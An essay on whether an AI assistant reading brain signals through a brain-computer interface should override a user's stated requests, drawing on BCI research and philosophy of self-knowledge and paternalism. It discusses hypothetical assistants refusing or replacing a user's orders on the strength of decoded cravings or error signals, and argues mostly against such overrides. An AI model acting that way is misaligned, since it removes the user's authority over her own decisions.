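# Whether an AI assistant should let brain signals override what a person tells it

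## What an assistant with access to brain signals can read, and how it can conflict with what a person says

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into input for a machine. For two decades, a small number of people with paralysis have used experimental BCIs to move cursors and robotic arms. An AI assistant, which might order groceries, answer mail and book appointments, could use a BCI as a source of information about its user's goals besides the user's words. A headset might pick up a craving, or the brain's reaction to a mistake, just as the person asks for something that seems to conflict with that signal. The question is then whether the assistant should go by the words or the signal.

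No assistant on general sale uses brain signals to override a spoken instruction. But companies and laboratories are developing parts that could be used to build one, and some of those parts already rely on software to work out what the user means.

### From decoding commands to inferring intent

On January 15, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it was investing in Merge Labs, a start-up that hopes to link brains and AI without placing implants in brain tissue. In the announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI anticipates "AI operating systems that can interpret intent" and work reliably with limited, noisy signals. A noisy signal leaves open what the person wants, so such a system can't just transcribe it. It has to infer the rest from a model of that particular user or of people in general.

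Merge is a long way from having a product. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) reported that Merge raised $252 million in its first funding round and quoted the company as thinking "in decades rather than years". It wants to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Merge had not said publicly what clinical or commercial uses it plans as of October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Bridge Neurotech, a rival that also uses ultrasound, was enrolling volunteers for its first human study that month, as Constantin reported in *'The pieces are finally in place'* (2026).

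Software that infers a user's intent already works in small laboratory tests. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a "copilot" that engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles tested with four people, one paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap of electrodes. A decoder turned the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, while a second AI system used a camera to track those movements, infer the goal and help the participant reach it. The paralysed participant moved four blocks into place in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, but could not do the task without it.

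In the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how the copilot assisted. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of an available block or target, it automatically picked up or put down a block. In four early trials with the paralysed participant, the software also scored the candidates by distance and direction of travel, and acted only on the best one. It once picked up the wrong block. A copilot like this is meant to complete instructions rather than contradict them, but the finished action now depends on a guess about what the person is trying to do as well as on the decoded movement.

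In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the machine more of the work. They used stored recordings of monkeys reaching for targets, taken from electrodes in the motor and premotor cortex, the areas that carry out and prepare movement. A brief stretch of that activity determined which of three cubes a simulated robot arm should pick up, and the arm's control software used camera images to carry out the movement. In training, every layout was paired with each of the three cubes, so the images alone did not show which cube was the target. The arm lifted the intended cube in 107 of 132 new scenes and never lifted a wrong one. The researchers then swapped in activity from a reach in a different direction. In the 16 scenes where another cube lay in that direction, the arm lifted that cube 13 times, lifted nothing three times and never lifted the original cube.

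That is good evidence that the neural signal, not the scene, determined the choice of object. It is little evidence yet about users, since no person or animal was controlling the arm. The system reads the signal once, at the start, and holds it fixed until the task ends, so a user who changed their mind midway could not use the neural signal to redirect the arm. Li and colleagues list tests with participants whose intent can change midway as future work.

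### How devices record brain activity, and how a decoder learns from it

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up electrical signals from the averaged firing of huge populations of neurons, as Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* explains. The skull and skin weaken these signals, but EEG is fast enough to detect a reaction within hundreds of milliseconds of the event that caused it. Companies already sell EEG headsets that score a wearer's focus or tiredness.

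Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the head to measure changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby brain tissue. Blood responds slowly, so Russell, Hincks and colleagues (2025), in *Visualization and workload with implicit fNIRS-based BCI*, cut their recordings into stretches of about 17 seconds, each long enough to hold one full response.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen too, and covers the whole brain, but the person has to lie in a scanner. *Штучний інтелект навчився читати думки*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН, describes an fMRI system that redraws the picture a person is looking at, though it once drew three sandwiches when the picture showed a cake. Its developers trained it on eight people who had each viewed about 9,000 images, and a new user needs an hour of scanning.

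Implants record from inside the skull and can pick up the firing of particular groups of neurons. Their use is limited because they require surgery, and Infobae reports that only about a hundred people worldwide have received one in clinical trials. Merge and Bridge are pursuing ultrasound to avoid that limit. Sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells and reveal the speed and direction of blood flow, which changes with neural activity.

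Interpreting these recordings requires a decoder, a statistical model that maps brain activity to a label such as a word, a movement or a level of craving. To build one, researchers need examples whose labels they already know. Lee and colleagues showed a participant a prompt such as "Left Leg" for 20 seconds while the person repeated that action, followed by two seconds of rest and another prompt. They then trained a neural network to predict the prompt from the EEG. Given new activity without a prompt, the network outputs the label that fits best.

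A decoder will use anything in the recording that predicts the label, relevant or not. Eye movements leave traces in EEG, and people look where they want a cursor to go. The UCLA team therefore ran a further round of training in which "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen, so that gaze direction no longer predicted the label.

Decoding a want is harder than decoding a movement. When an experimenter prompts someone to move a leg, the prompt labels the brain data, but inner states have no such ready label. *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) explains that Conduit, a company that wants to turn thought into text, uses brain activity to predict what the person wrote at the time. A craving decoder fitted to people's own ratings would also depend on what those people said, which matters if someone proposes to use its output against them. Most systems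 also need fitting to each user, and *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 to 30 per cent of users never gain reliable control.

### Three sources of evidence, and two kinds of brain signal

An assistant with a decoder can draw on three sources of evidence about its user's goals. A *stated instruction* is what the person deliberately tells the assistant to do. *Choice evidence* is what the person's behaviour suggests they want, based on what they pick, buy, cancel or keep doing. A *decoded neural state* is a decoder's estimate of a want, an intention or a reaction, made from brain activity that the person did not intend as communication.

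That last condition matters because brain activity can also carry an instruction. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man, T15, who intentionally moves his computer's mouse pointer by imagining movements, on average for about two hours a day. A *deliberate neural command* of this sort is a stated instruction and should have the same authority as a spoken one. Otherwise, people who cannot speak or type would lose authority over their own devices because of their disability. An *involuntary neural signal*, such as a craving response or a reaction to an error, is only evidence, even if it is good evidence, because the person has not told the assistant anything.

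Engineers make a similar distinction. *BrainForm* (2025) sorts interfaces into active, reactive and passive ones. Active interfaces use intentional acts such as imagining a movement. Reactive ones detect the brain's response to something the user attends to, and passive ones monitor states such as emotion "without user control". The person's purpose, rather than the type of signal, determines whether a signal is a command or only evidence. For example, a person who spells by attending to one flashing letter among many relies on an automatic brain response, but issues a command by choosing where to attend.

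In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016), participants watched a cursor move around a four-by-four grid with a target in one corner. After each move, an EEG decoder classified the participant's reaction as "correct" or "incorrect", and the software made further moves in that direction more likely after a "correct" reaction and less likely after an "incorrect" one. The cursor needed 27 moves on average to reach the target when it moved at random and 13 with the decoder, while a simulated cursor that used the target's location needed 10. The participants did not know that they were influencing the cursor. They wanted it to reach the corner in the sense that this was the task, but they never instructed it to go there.

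Some brain signals are hard to classify as commands because they come before the person consciously tries to act. Nancy Smith, a paralysed pianist described in Scientific American, played simple tunes by imagining the keys. Her implant detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to, so the piano seemed to her to play itself, even though she was about to command those notes. In one of the monkey recordings that Li and colleagues used, activity from before the signal to move was enough to drive 20 complete grasps in 30 scenes. But people also prepare actions that they then hold back, and an interface that acts on preparation takes away their chance to change their minds.

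Bashkansky imagines a morning in 2027 when a headband sends her decoded thoughts to an AI agent every ten seconds. While she makes coffee, she briefly recalls what she wants to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day, and the agent starts updating a chart for the meeting. She gave an instruction when she switched on the automatic sending, but not when she thought about the lunch. Her scene is a hopeful forecast, but it shows how easily a general permission could replace specific commands.

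### What the assistant can do about a conflict

Synchron, whose implant sits in a blood vessel at the brain's surface, has already encountered a small conflict of this kind, in which the same device picks up both a user's deliberate command and evidence against it. Users select on-screen options by imagining that they move a foot. Scientific American reports that, in unpublished work, the company's researchers found an error signal that appears just before a user selects an unintended option, slightly before the user is aware of the mistake.

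Software that detects an error signal after a selection can respond in several ways. The mildest is to ignore the signal and let the selection stand. It could also carry out the selection and mention that it may have been a slip, ask for confirmation first, or hold the selection for a few seconds so that the user can cancel. A stronger response is to refuse the selection, and the strongest is to undo it and make the one the software thinks the user intended.

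An assistant *overrides* a person when it acts against their current stated instruction because of other evidence, whether by refusing or by doing the opposite. Mentioning the signal or asking the person what they want is not an override, because the person still decides. Whether a delay counts depends on its effect. Pausing for a few seconds on a menu does little harm, but making someone wait an hour for a taxi to the airport amounts to refusing. Doing the opposite requires more knowledge than refusing, because an error signal suggests that something is wrong without identifying what would be right. The right choice is obvious when a screen has two options, but not when it has thirty.

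Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, notes that automatic correction would make the device faster but would also mean acting on the user's behalf. He wonders whether users will ever switch on a feature that acts for them without their consent. Most people would probably accept it for a mistaken menu selection, but the consequences are more serious when the decoder's output concerns what someone wants.

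### Three cases

Take a hypothetical user, Dana, whose assistant can shop and make bookings for her and receives the output of a decoder she wears.

In January Dana tells the assistant, "Never order me alcohol, even if I ask." In March she asks for a bottle of wine, and the decoder labels her state as craving. The conflict is between her two statements. The craving is consistent with her March request, since she wants wine and says so, but it is a reason to doubt that her January instruction has lapsed, because she may have had such a state in mind when she gave it. The assistant could refuse the wine on the January instruction alone, without the decoder.

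Suppose instead that Dana has given no earlier instruction. She asks for wine, and the decoder detects the brain's response to noticing a mistake. That signal is the only reason to hesitate. She may have seen the wrong bottle on the screen, misspoken, winced at the price, or felt that she should not be drinking. In the experiment by Zander and colleagues, the software could use "incorrect" signals to work out where to move the cursor because the cursor had at most eight possible moves and one target corner. Dana's request has no such fixed set of options, so the assistant cannot tell from the signal alone what to do.

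The gym example adds evidence from behaviour. Dana keeps asking the assistant to book sessions but always cancels them, and the decoder labels her brain activity as dread whenever one comes up. Her behaviour and her brain activity are both evidence against what she says she wants. They may not be independent evidence, though, because the dread could be causing the cancellations. Many people also dread things they sincerely want to do, so it is unclear whether she doesn't want to go or the cancellations are keeping her from something she does want.

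People who would settle these cases differently disagree about what gives evidence its authority. One view holds that a person's sincere word about their own mind outranks an observer's reading of it, so the assistant should order Dana's wine in the second case. Opponents of paternalism, which is interfering with a person's choice against their will for their own good, would also order it, because they think the decision is hers even if she is mistaken about what she wants. Those who trust choices over words would look at the cancelled sessions and stop booking them. Defenders of neural evidence reply that words and choices can both be wrong in ways that brain signals might correct. Anyone who thinks people may bind their later selves will side with what Dana wanted in January. Others would weigh everything the assistant knows and ask her when the evidence conflicts.

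## First-person authority: the case for taking a person's word about their own mind

People normally accept Dana's word that she wants a bottle of wine, but if her neighbour says she wants one, they may ask how he knows. Philosophers use the term *first-person authority* for the standing that a person's sincere word about their own mind has and an observer's word lacks. If this difference holds even when the observer has a brain decoder, an assistant has a reason to go by what Dana says when the decoder indicates otherwise.

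Few present-day defenders of first-person authority think that people are infallible about themselves, and the claim covers only sincere statements. It is also separate from the claim that people may decide for themselves even when they are mistaken about what they want. Defenders disagree about where the authority comes from, which matters here because a good brain scanner might undermine some of the proposed sources but would leave others intact.

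### Better access, and what a scanner would do to it

The oldest explanation, which philosophers usually trace to Descartes, is that people have *privileged access* to their own minds. They are aware of their experiences directly, while everyone else must infer them from outward signs. In *Brainreading of perceptual experiences*, the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont gives the example of someone who reports seeing a pink elephant. There may be no elephant, but on the traditional view nobody is entitled to deny that the person is experiencing one.

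De Vignemont then asks who has more authority when a subject and a scientist disagree, if brain imaging lets the scientist know as well as the subject, or better, what the subject is seeing or even hallucinating. The answer is uncomfortable for a believer in privileged access, because if a person's word carries extra weight only because she knows her own mind better than others do, it should lose that weight once someone else knows it better.

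The scientist would first have to show that the imaging is accurate. For hallucinations, as for cravings, that means comparing the decoder's output with what subjects say, which relies on the same first-person authority that the imaging would replace. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, go further and argue that consciousness science could not start without first-person evidence. But this justifies relying on self-reports in general, not accepting every one. If a decoder had agreed with a subject a thousand times and disagreed once, when she was half asleep, the scientist could reasonably suspect that she was wrong.

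### Davidson: speakers and their interpreters

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that better access to one's own mind did not explain first-person authority. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), which opens with his 1984 essay on the subject, he objects that this explanation doesn't show why people should see any better when they inspect their own minds than when they inspect someone else's. He also rejects the comparison with an eyewitness. A court can discredit a witness who is short-sighted or prejudiced, but a person keeps a special claim to be right about her own attitudes even after someone has shown that she was wrong about one of them.

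Davidson looks for the source of first-person authority in how people understand speech. Suppose he says "Wagner died happy", and both he and his listener know that he holds the sentence true and that he knows what he means by it. Then Davidson knows what he believes, but his listener may not, because she may have misunderstood the sentence. To explain this difference, we therefore have to explain why we should presume that speakers, but not their listeners, know what the speakers' words mean.

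To answer that, he imagines two people who share no language and must learn to communicate. The listener has only the speaker's sounds and the events around them to go on. If the speaker used his sounds at random, she couldn't interpret him. If he uses them consistently enough for her to interpret, they mostly mean what he intends, since she is his only audience and no dictionary fixes their meaning. He can make occasional mistakes, but it makes no sense to wonder whether he is generally wrong about his own meaning. The listener could be generally wrong about it, because she always has to work out what he means.

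Davidson applies this to desires and intentions as well as beliefs, though not to the same degree. Someone who says she intends to lock the door by turning the key speaks with direct authority about wanting the door locked and believing the key will lock it. She has less authority about whether that desire and belief cause her to turn the key.

His argument would hold even with a very good scanner, because a decoder's output needs interpretation too. Somebody had to decide which brain activity to label "craving". But the argument gives Dana only limited protection, because it assumes that the speaker knows he holds his sentence true. The parallel assumption for wants is that Dana knows she finds the wine desirable. Someone with a decoder would probably understand "Order me a bottle of wine" but might still dispute that assumption.

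### Expressing a want and making up one's mind

Dorit Bar-On, in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), treats speech about one's own mind as continuous with natural expression. A small child reaches for a teddy bear. Later she says "Teddy!", and later still "I want Teddy." On Bar-On's account, the sentence expresses the want directly, much as the reach does, and the child doesn't have to inspect herself first. Philosophers call such a statement an *avowal*. Unlike a reach, it can be true or false, but it would be odd to ask the child how she found out that she wanted the bear.

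If Bar-On is right, an observer who contradicts an avowal is not correcting a faulty observation, because the speaker made none. This view fits spontaneous requests well, but it fits less well when people have to think before they answer, as they might if a doctor asked whether they really wanted to stop drinking. People can also say "I'd love to come" out of politeness, or order the usual out of habit, and then their words may not express a want.

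Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) is most convincing about answers that take thought. A person who wonders whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky rather than examining her own mind. Moran argues that people normally work out what they intend to do in the same way, by considering what to do. Their answer is true because they have made up their minds. Even an observer who could predict very accurately what Dana will decide about the wine would not be making the decision.

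Moran contrasts this with a patient who learns in psychoanalysis that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. She may accept the analyst's evidence and still not think the parent did anything to deserve anger. She then knows about her anger only as another person might, and it remains foreign to her. Similarly, a decoded craving could be a fact about Dana that she may have to take into account, but not her answer to the question of whether to have wine.

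Moran's account works for beliefs and intentions because they respond to reasons, but appetites often don't. Thirst does not go away when someone concludes that there is no point in drinking, and few smokers have stopped wanting cigarettes by deciding to. On this account, people therefore have more authority over what they will try to do than over what they crave.

### Räikkä: a scan gives no assurance

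The Finnish philosopher Juha Räikkä argued in 2020 that even if a machine could read people's mental states perfectly, it could not replace what they say.

He starts from the idea that an assertion is an act. When an engineer tells drivers that a bridge will hold, she gives them an assurance and becomes answerable for it. They can ask for her reasons, and they can blame her if it collapses. A scan might reveal just as reliably that she believes the bridge will hold, but she doesn't assure the drivers of anything by having that belief. If they rely on the scan, they are using evidence they gathered about her, and they are responsible for what they conclude from it. Even a perfectly accurate scanner would therefore not provide the assurance that people give when they tell each other something.

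Moran had defended a similar account of testimony, the *assurance view*, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). On this view, a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe a statement by taking responsibility for its truth. This kind of reason differs from that given by a photograph, which is evidence of what happened whether or not anyone meant it to be.

Räikkä makes an exception for deliberate "mental assertions". If a person formed a thought in order to assert it, knowing that a device would pass it on, she would give an assurance just as if she had spoken. The same distinction separates deliberate neural commands from involuntary neural signals. It also counts against the headband Bashkansky imagines, which would mostly send thoughts its wearer had never asserted to anyone.

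The argument changes when people speak about their own wants. The engineer assures drivers that the bridge will hold, and if a scan shows that she believes it, they still don't know whether it will. But when a perfect scan shows that Dana wants wine, it establishes the very fact she would be reporting. In principle, a perfect scanner could therefore provide all the information about a person's wants that a sincere report does.

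But "Order me a bottle of wine" is an instruction as well as a report. By giving it, Dana authorises a purchase and accepts the bill. If she complains when the bottle arrives, the assistant's makers can point out that she asked for it. They couldn't say that if the assistant had bought the wine because a decoder detected a craving, however accurate the decoder was. The assurance argument therefore applies better to instructions than to reports of wants.

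First-person authority is a strong objection to an assistant that buys things nobody ordered or does the opposite of what its user asked, but a weaker objection to one that hesitates. An assurance can be sincere and still doubtful. A driver who sees cracks in a bridge has a reason to stop even if an engineer has said it is safe.

### The evidence that people misread themselves

All these accounts allow for mistakes, but they would lose most of their practical force if people were usually mistaken. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They argued that people explain themselves mostly by applying everyday theories about cause and effect.

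In what philosophers now call the stocking case, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and almost everybody denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer asked. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

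People also reported influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some of the copies left out a passage about a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read a portfolio about a woman, rated her on four counts, and said how facts such as her looks had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the portfolio, estimated how such facts would affect them. The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both groups were accurate about the ratings of intelligence. On the other three ratings, the participants' accounts bore almost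 no relation to the true effects, with correlations from −0.31 to 0.14, and the outsiders were no more or less accurate. If the participants had been able to identify the real influences by introspection, they should have been more accurate than people who were only guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some participants might have denied an influence to avoid looking silly.

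Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University found a way to get people to explain choices they had not made. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes the original experiment, published the year before. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to swap the chosen face for the other, then asked participants why they had made their choice. Participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. In a follow-up, 80 people each judged 15 pairs, three of which were swapped, with four seconds per pair. They noticed 27.5 per cent of the swaps.

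Participants who missed a swap gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. One explained, "I like big eyes." In the original experiment, independent raters found these explanations as emotional, specific and certain as the explanations of real choices. A computer analysis of the follow-up also found very few differences between the two kinds of explanation. The researchers call the effect *choice blindness*.

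Some participants may notice a swap and keep quiet, perhaps out of politeness. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported only about 10 per cent of swaps on the spot, but the rate rose to between 55 and 58 per cent when the researchers asked afterwards. The low figures for immediate detection may therefore exaggerate how much people miss, although the later question may have put the idea into their heads.

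For an assistant, choice blindness is mainly a reason to be careful with feedback. The participants had a preference when they pointed at a face, but seconds later they had lost track of which face they chose. So if an assistant replaced Dana's order with its own guess, she might not complain, and its designers might take her silence as proof that the guess was right. She might even come to like the substitute. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people liked an option more after choosing it. Dana's original order is therefore better evidence of what she wanted than her acceptance of the substitute.

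### Causes, experiences and goals

Most of these errors concern why people chose, not what they chose. The passers-by were wrong about the effect of position, but nothing in the study suggests that they misreported which stockings they thought were best. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) uses this distinction to argue that sceptics have mistaken the proper target of introspection, which is the process of deciding rather than the psychological causes of the decision. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know their current sensations. They added that almost all psychologists and philosophers would say people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does.

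People can report even causes more accurately than the 1977 results suggest. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,144 people in total, published as *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

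Morris and colleagues also repeated the comparison with outsiders. Participants described their own weights better than observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy. The task did suit self-knowledge, because every attribute was in plain view and the researchers had not arranged for an unlikely factor, such as position on a table, to influence the choice.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a harder objection to the reply, because he questions the self-knowledge that seems most secure. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make gross mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect carefully. Many believe that they see most of the scene in front of them clearly, until they try to identify a playing card at the edge of their vision. People also disagree about whether thinking has a feel of its own, apart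 from images and inner speech, and more introspection doesn't settle the disagreement. He also describes his wife remarking that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He checks and sincerely finds no anger, but he is wrong, because his wife can judge his mood more accurately from his face than he can by introspection.

If a person's face can show anger they haven't noticed, their brain activity might too. Nisbett and Wilson's review describes similar cases. In one, people who feared snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own steady heartbeat. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but they did not report being less afraid. In most of the studies of this type that Nisbett and Wilson found, the experiment changed people's behaviour or bodily responses without significantly changing what they said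 they felt.

The people who approached the boa may have been as frightened as they said, but brave enough to do it anyway. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of research in which reported fear, behaviour and bodily responses did not match. Some patients report intense fear while their heart rate stays normal, and others show the reverse. Beta-blockers can slow a racing heart without relieving the anxiety. The researchers argue that fear is the experience itself, and that treatments have disappointed because they targeted responses that are easier to measure. Their explanation for the disappointing treatments has not been established, but the mismatches are enough to show that a bodily or neural signal can differ from a report without refuting it.

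How much weight Dana's word about a goal deserves depends on the kind of goal. An urge for a glass of wine is close to a current experience, so her word about it is good evidence, though Schwitzgebel gives reasons to think she could miss it or misdescribe it. Her word about her intention to order a bottle is better evidence, because she settles what she intends by deciding. A long-standing goal, such as getting fit, shows over months in what she does, feels and says, and Davidson gives this spread over time as the reason people can be wrong about their attitudes. A friend may realise that Dana has lost interest in the gym before she does. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence suggests that she may know little more than a stranger would about why she wants any of these things.

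Davidson concedes that people have no direct authority over unconscious wants. He adds that, for psychoanalysts, often the only solid proof that such a want existed is that the patient comes to recognise it without inferring it. That would make the person the final authority even on a goal that an observer noticed first. Choice blindness is a reason for caution, because people can readily accept and explain a preference someone else has supplied.

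### Dana asks for wine

In Dana's second case, the only reason to hesitate over her request for wine is an error response. Her authority is strongest over statements like this request, which concerns what she intends now rather than her motives or what she will want next year.

The error response does not contradict Dana's word, because it doesn't show what struck her as wrong. To conclude that she doesn't want wine, the assistant would have to add a theory about her. It would then be much like the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, who relied on general ideas about what motivates people. A decoder that could identify what Dana thought was wrong, and had a long record of getting this right, would be a stronger challenge to her word.

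The signal may mean that she misspoke and wanted wine vinegar, which would weaken her instruction. Davidson's presumption that speakers know what they mean holds for their speech in general and allows for slips like this one. The assistant therefore has a reason to read the order back to her, which takes a few seconds and leaves the decision with her. If she confirms it, she almost certainly did not misspeak. She may still think that the bottle costs too much or that she shouldn't be drinking, and the decoder may pick up another error response as she says yes. But in placing the order she has weighed those doubts or chosen to ignore them, so the assistant should buy the wine.

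## The case against overriding people for their own good

Suppose a decoder could show beyond doubt that Dana does not want the wine she is asking for, or that she would be better off without it. Much of the case for first-person authority would no longer hold, because it depends on people knowing or deciding what they want. Opponents of paternalism would still want the assistant to buy the bottle, because they think the decision is hers either way.

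### Mill on who should decide

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Other people may advise him, even when he doesn't want advice, but "he himself is the final judge".

Part of Mill's defence is that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. Those who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or may be misapplied even when true. His strongest argument against public interference was that it would probably go wrong.

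A good decoder would weaken this defence, because it would give an observer the kind of knowledge of Dana's feelings that Mill thought only she could have. The defence would still have some force, because a decoder fitted to other people's brains applies a general presumption to her and records nothing about her circumstances, such as the friends she has invited to dinner.

Mill also valued choosing for its own sake. In a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, he wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, holds that the appeal to good results can establish only a presumption against interference, while the argument from the value of choosing gives free choice an absolute value. More accurate decoders might overcome the presumption in some cases, but they do not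 affect the second argument, which does not depend on people choosing well.

Dworkin thinks even the second argument leaves room for some paternalism. Mill would not enforce a contract in which someone sold himself into slavery, because that choice would end the person's freedom to make others. He was much less willing to interfere with drinking. He objected to limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because he thought this treated working people as children.

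### Checking a choice without judging it

Mill's *On Liberty* allows a passer-by to seize someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by may only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. A company selling a craving decoder could claim that its device detects when someone is too excited or absorbed to think properly.

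The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned Mill's exception into a general test. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he counts a choice as fully voluntary when a person makes it knowing the relevant facts and free from pressure or compulsion. Ignorance, impulsiveness, drink and clouded judgement all make it less voluntary. Someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, thinking it is salt, has not chosen to eat arsenic, so a friend who knocks the plate away does not override his choice.

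Feinberg would let the state stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when the state must intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. Philosophers now call this *soft paternalism*. *Hard paternalism* sometimes also allows interference with a choice that everyone agrees is voluntary and informed, because the choice is bad for the person.

Feinberg applies the test to Richard Roe, whose doctor refuses to prescribe a drug because it will injure him. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, he is mistaken about a medical fact, so he isn't choosing the injury. If he says he wants to be injured, his request is so odd that the state may presume something is wrong with him until he convinces an impartial panel otherwise. The hardest case is when Roe says the pleasure will be worth the damage. Feinberg thinks the state can't dismiss this as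 sick without taking on powers that it will misuse, although he would presume the choice was nonvoluntary if the drug gave an hour's mild euphoria followed by a painful death. In each case he aims to establish whether the choice "really is his", and he treats its wisdom only as evidence of that.

This test gives a decoder limited scope to override a choice. Feinberg places most choices somewhere between fully voluntary and completely involuntary, so a device that detects some excitement or craving has not found anything unusual. He also thinks that even substantially nonvoluntary choices deserve protection unless there is good reason to judge them dangerous. For example, nobody should stop a drunk from walking home along a safe road. Likewise, even if a craving reading showed that an adult's judgement was impaired, it would not justify refusing her a bottle of wine unless something else made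 that bottle dangerous for her.

### Why an instruction is more than evidence

Most definitions of paternalism require the paternalist to be acting for the other person's good. Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher of law, disagreed in a 2000 article, which Groll (2012) quotes in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*. On her account, someone acts paternalistically if he substitutes his judgement for another person's, in a matter that is hers to decide, because he thinks he knows better or could manage it better.

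*Identity Threat* illustrates the idea with two women, Tina and Ursula. Tina thinks she is the better judge of where Ursula should study, so she tilts the decision toward her own view. Ursula may agree that Tina knows more about education and still resent what she did, because knowing more does not entitle Tina to direct choices that mainly concern Ursula.

Shiffrin's account covers a kind of override that the usual definition misses. An assistant might refuse Dana's wine for reasons unrelated to her health, because its designers trusted the decoder's estimate of her wants more than her words. The software may have no motives of its own, but its designers do. They could truthfully say they were trying to give her what she wanted, but they would still have substituted their estimate for her decision.

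The philosopher Daniel Groll compares two hospital patients to explain what respecting a decision requires. Bob, who has had a stroke, needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands the operation and refuses it. Carl needs the same operation and also refuses, but he is confused, does not grasp the risks, and has never been competent to make such decisions. Carl's decision-maker might still spare him the operation, perhaps because forcing it on him would do more harm than good.

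Both men get their way because they want it, but their wishes play different roles. Carl's refusal is one consideration about his good, and it happens to outweigh the others. Groll calls such a wish *substantially decisive*. Bob's wish is *structurally decisive*, meaning that it settles the matter and his doctor should not weigh it against his good.

Groll then imagines the doctor telling Bob that she has decided against surgery because he does not want it. Bob gets what he asked for, but he can fairly object that the decision was not hers to make. Dana could object in the same way if her assistant bought the wine only after the decoder confirmed that she wanted it, because a different reading would have stopped the purchase.

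The difference is clearest in how evidence affects claims and demands. If a man says a shop is open but three neighbours say it has closed, his listener has less reason to believe him, and once she knows it has closed, she has none. But as Groll points out, a person can know that meeting a demand will do no good and still have a reason to meet it.

When Dana orders wine, she is deciding to buy a bottle, not estimating her own wants, and, as the assurance argument adds, she is making herself answerable for it. Suppose her request makes it 95 per cent likely that she wants wine, and the decoder then gives a reading 40 times as likely if she does not want it as if she does. If her request were only evidence, the probability that she wants wine would drop to about 32 per cent, and the assistant would have grounds to refuse. A better decoder would lower the probability further, but it would not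 cancel her decision.

Evidence can justify setting aside her request for wine if it shows that she said the wrong word, was being threatened, or has since changed her mind and cancelled. Each is a reason to think that she gave no valid instruction or that it no longer stands, but proof that she would be happier without the wine is not a reason to think either.

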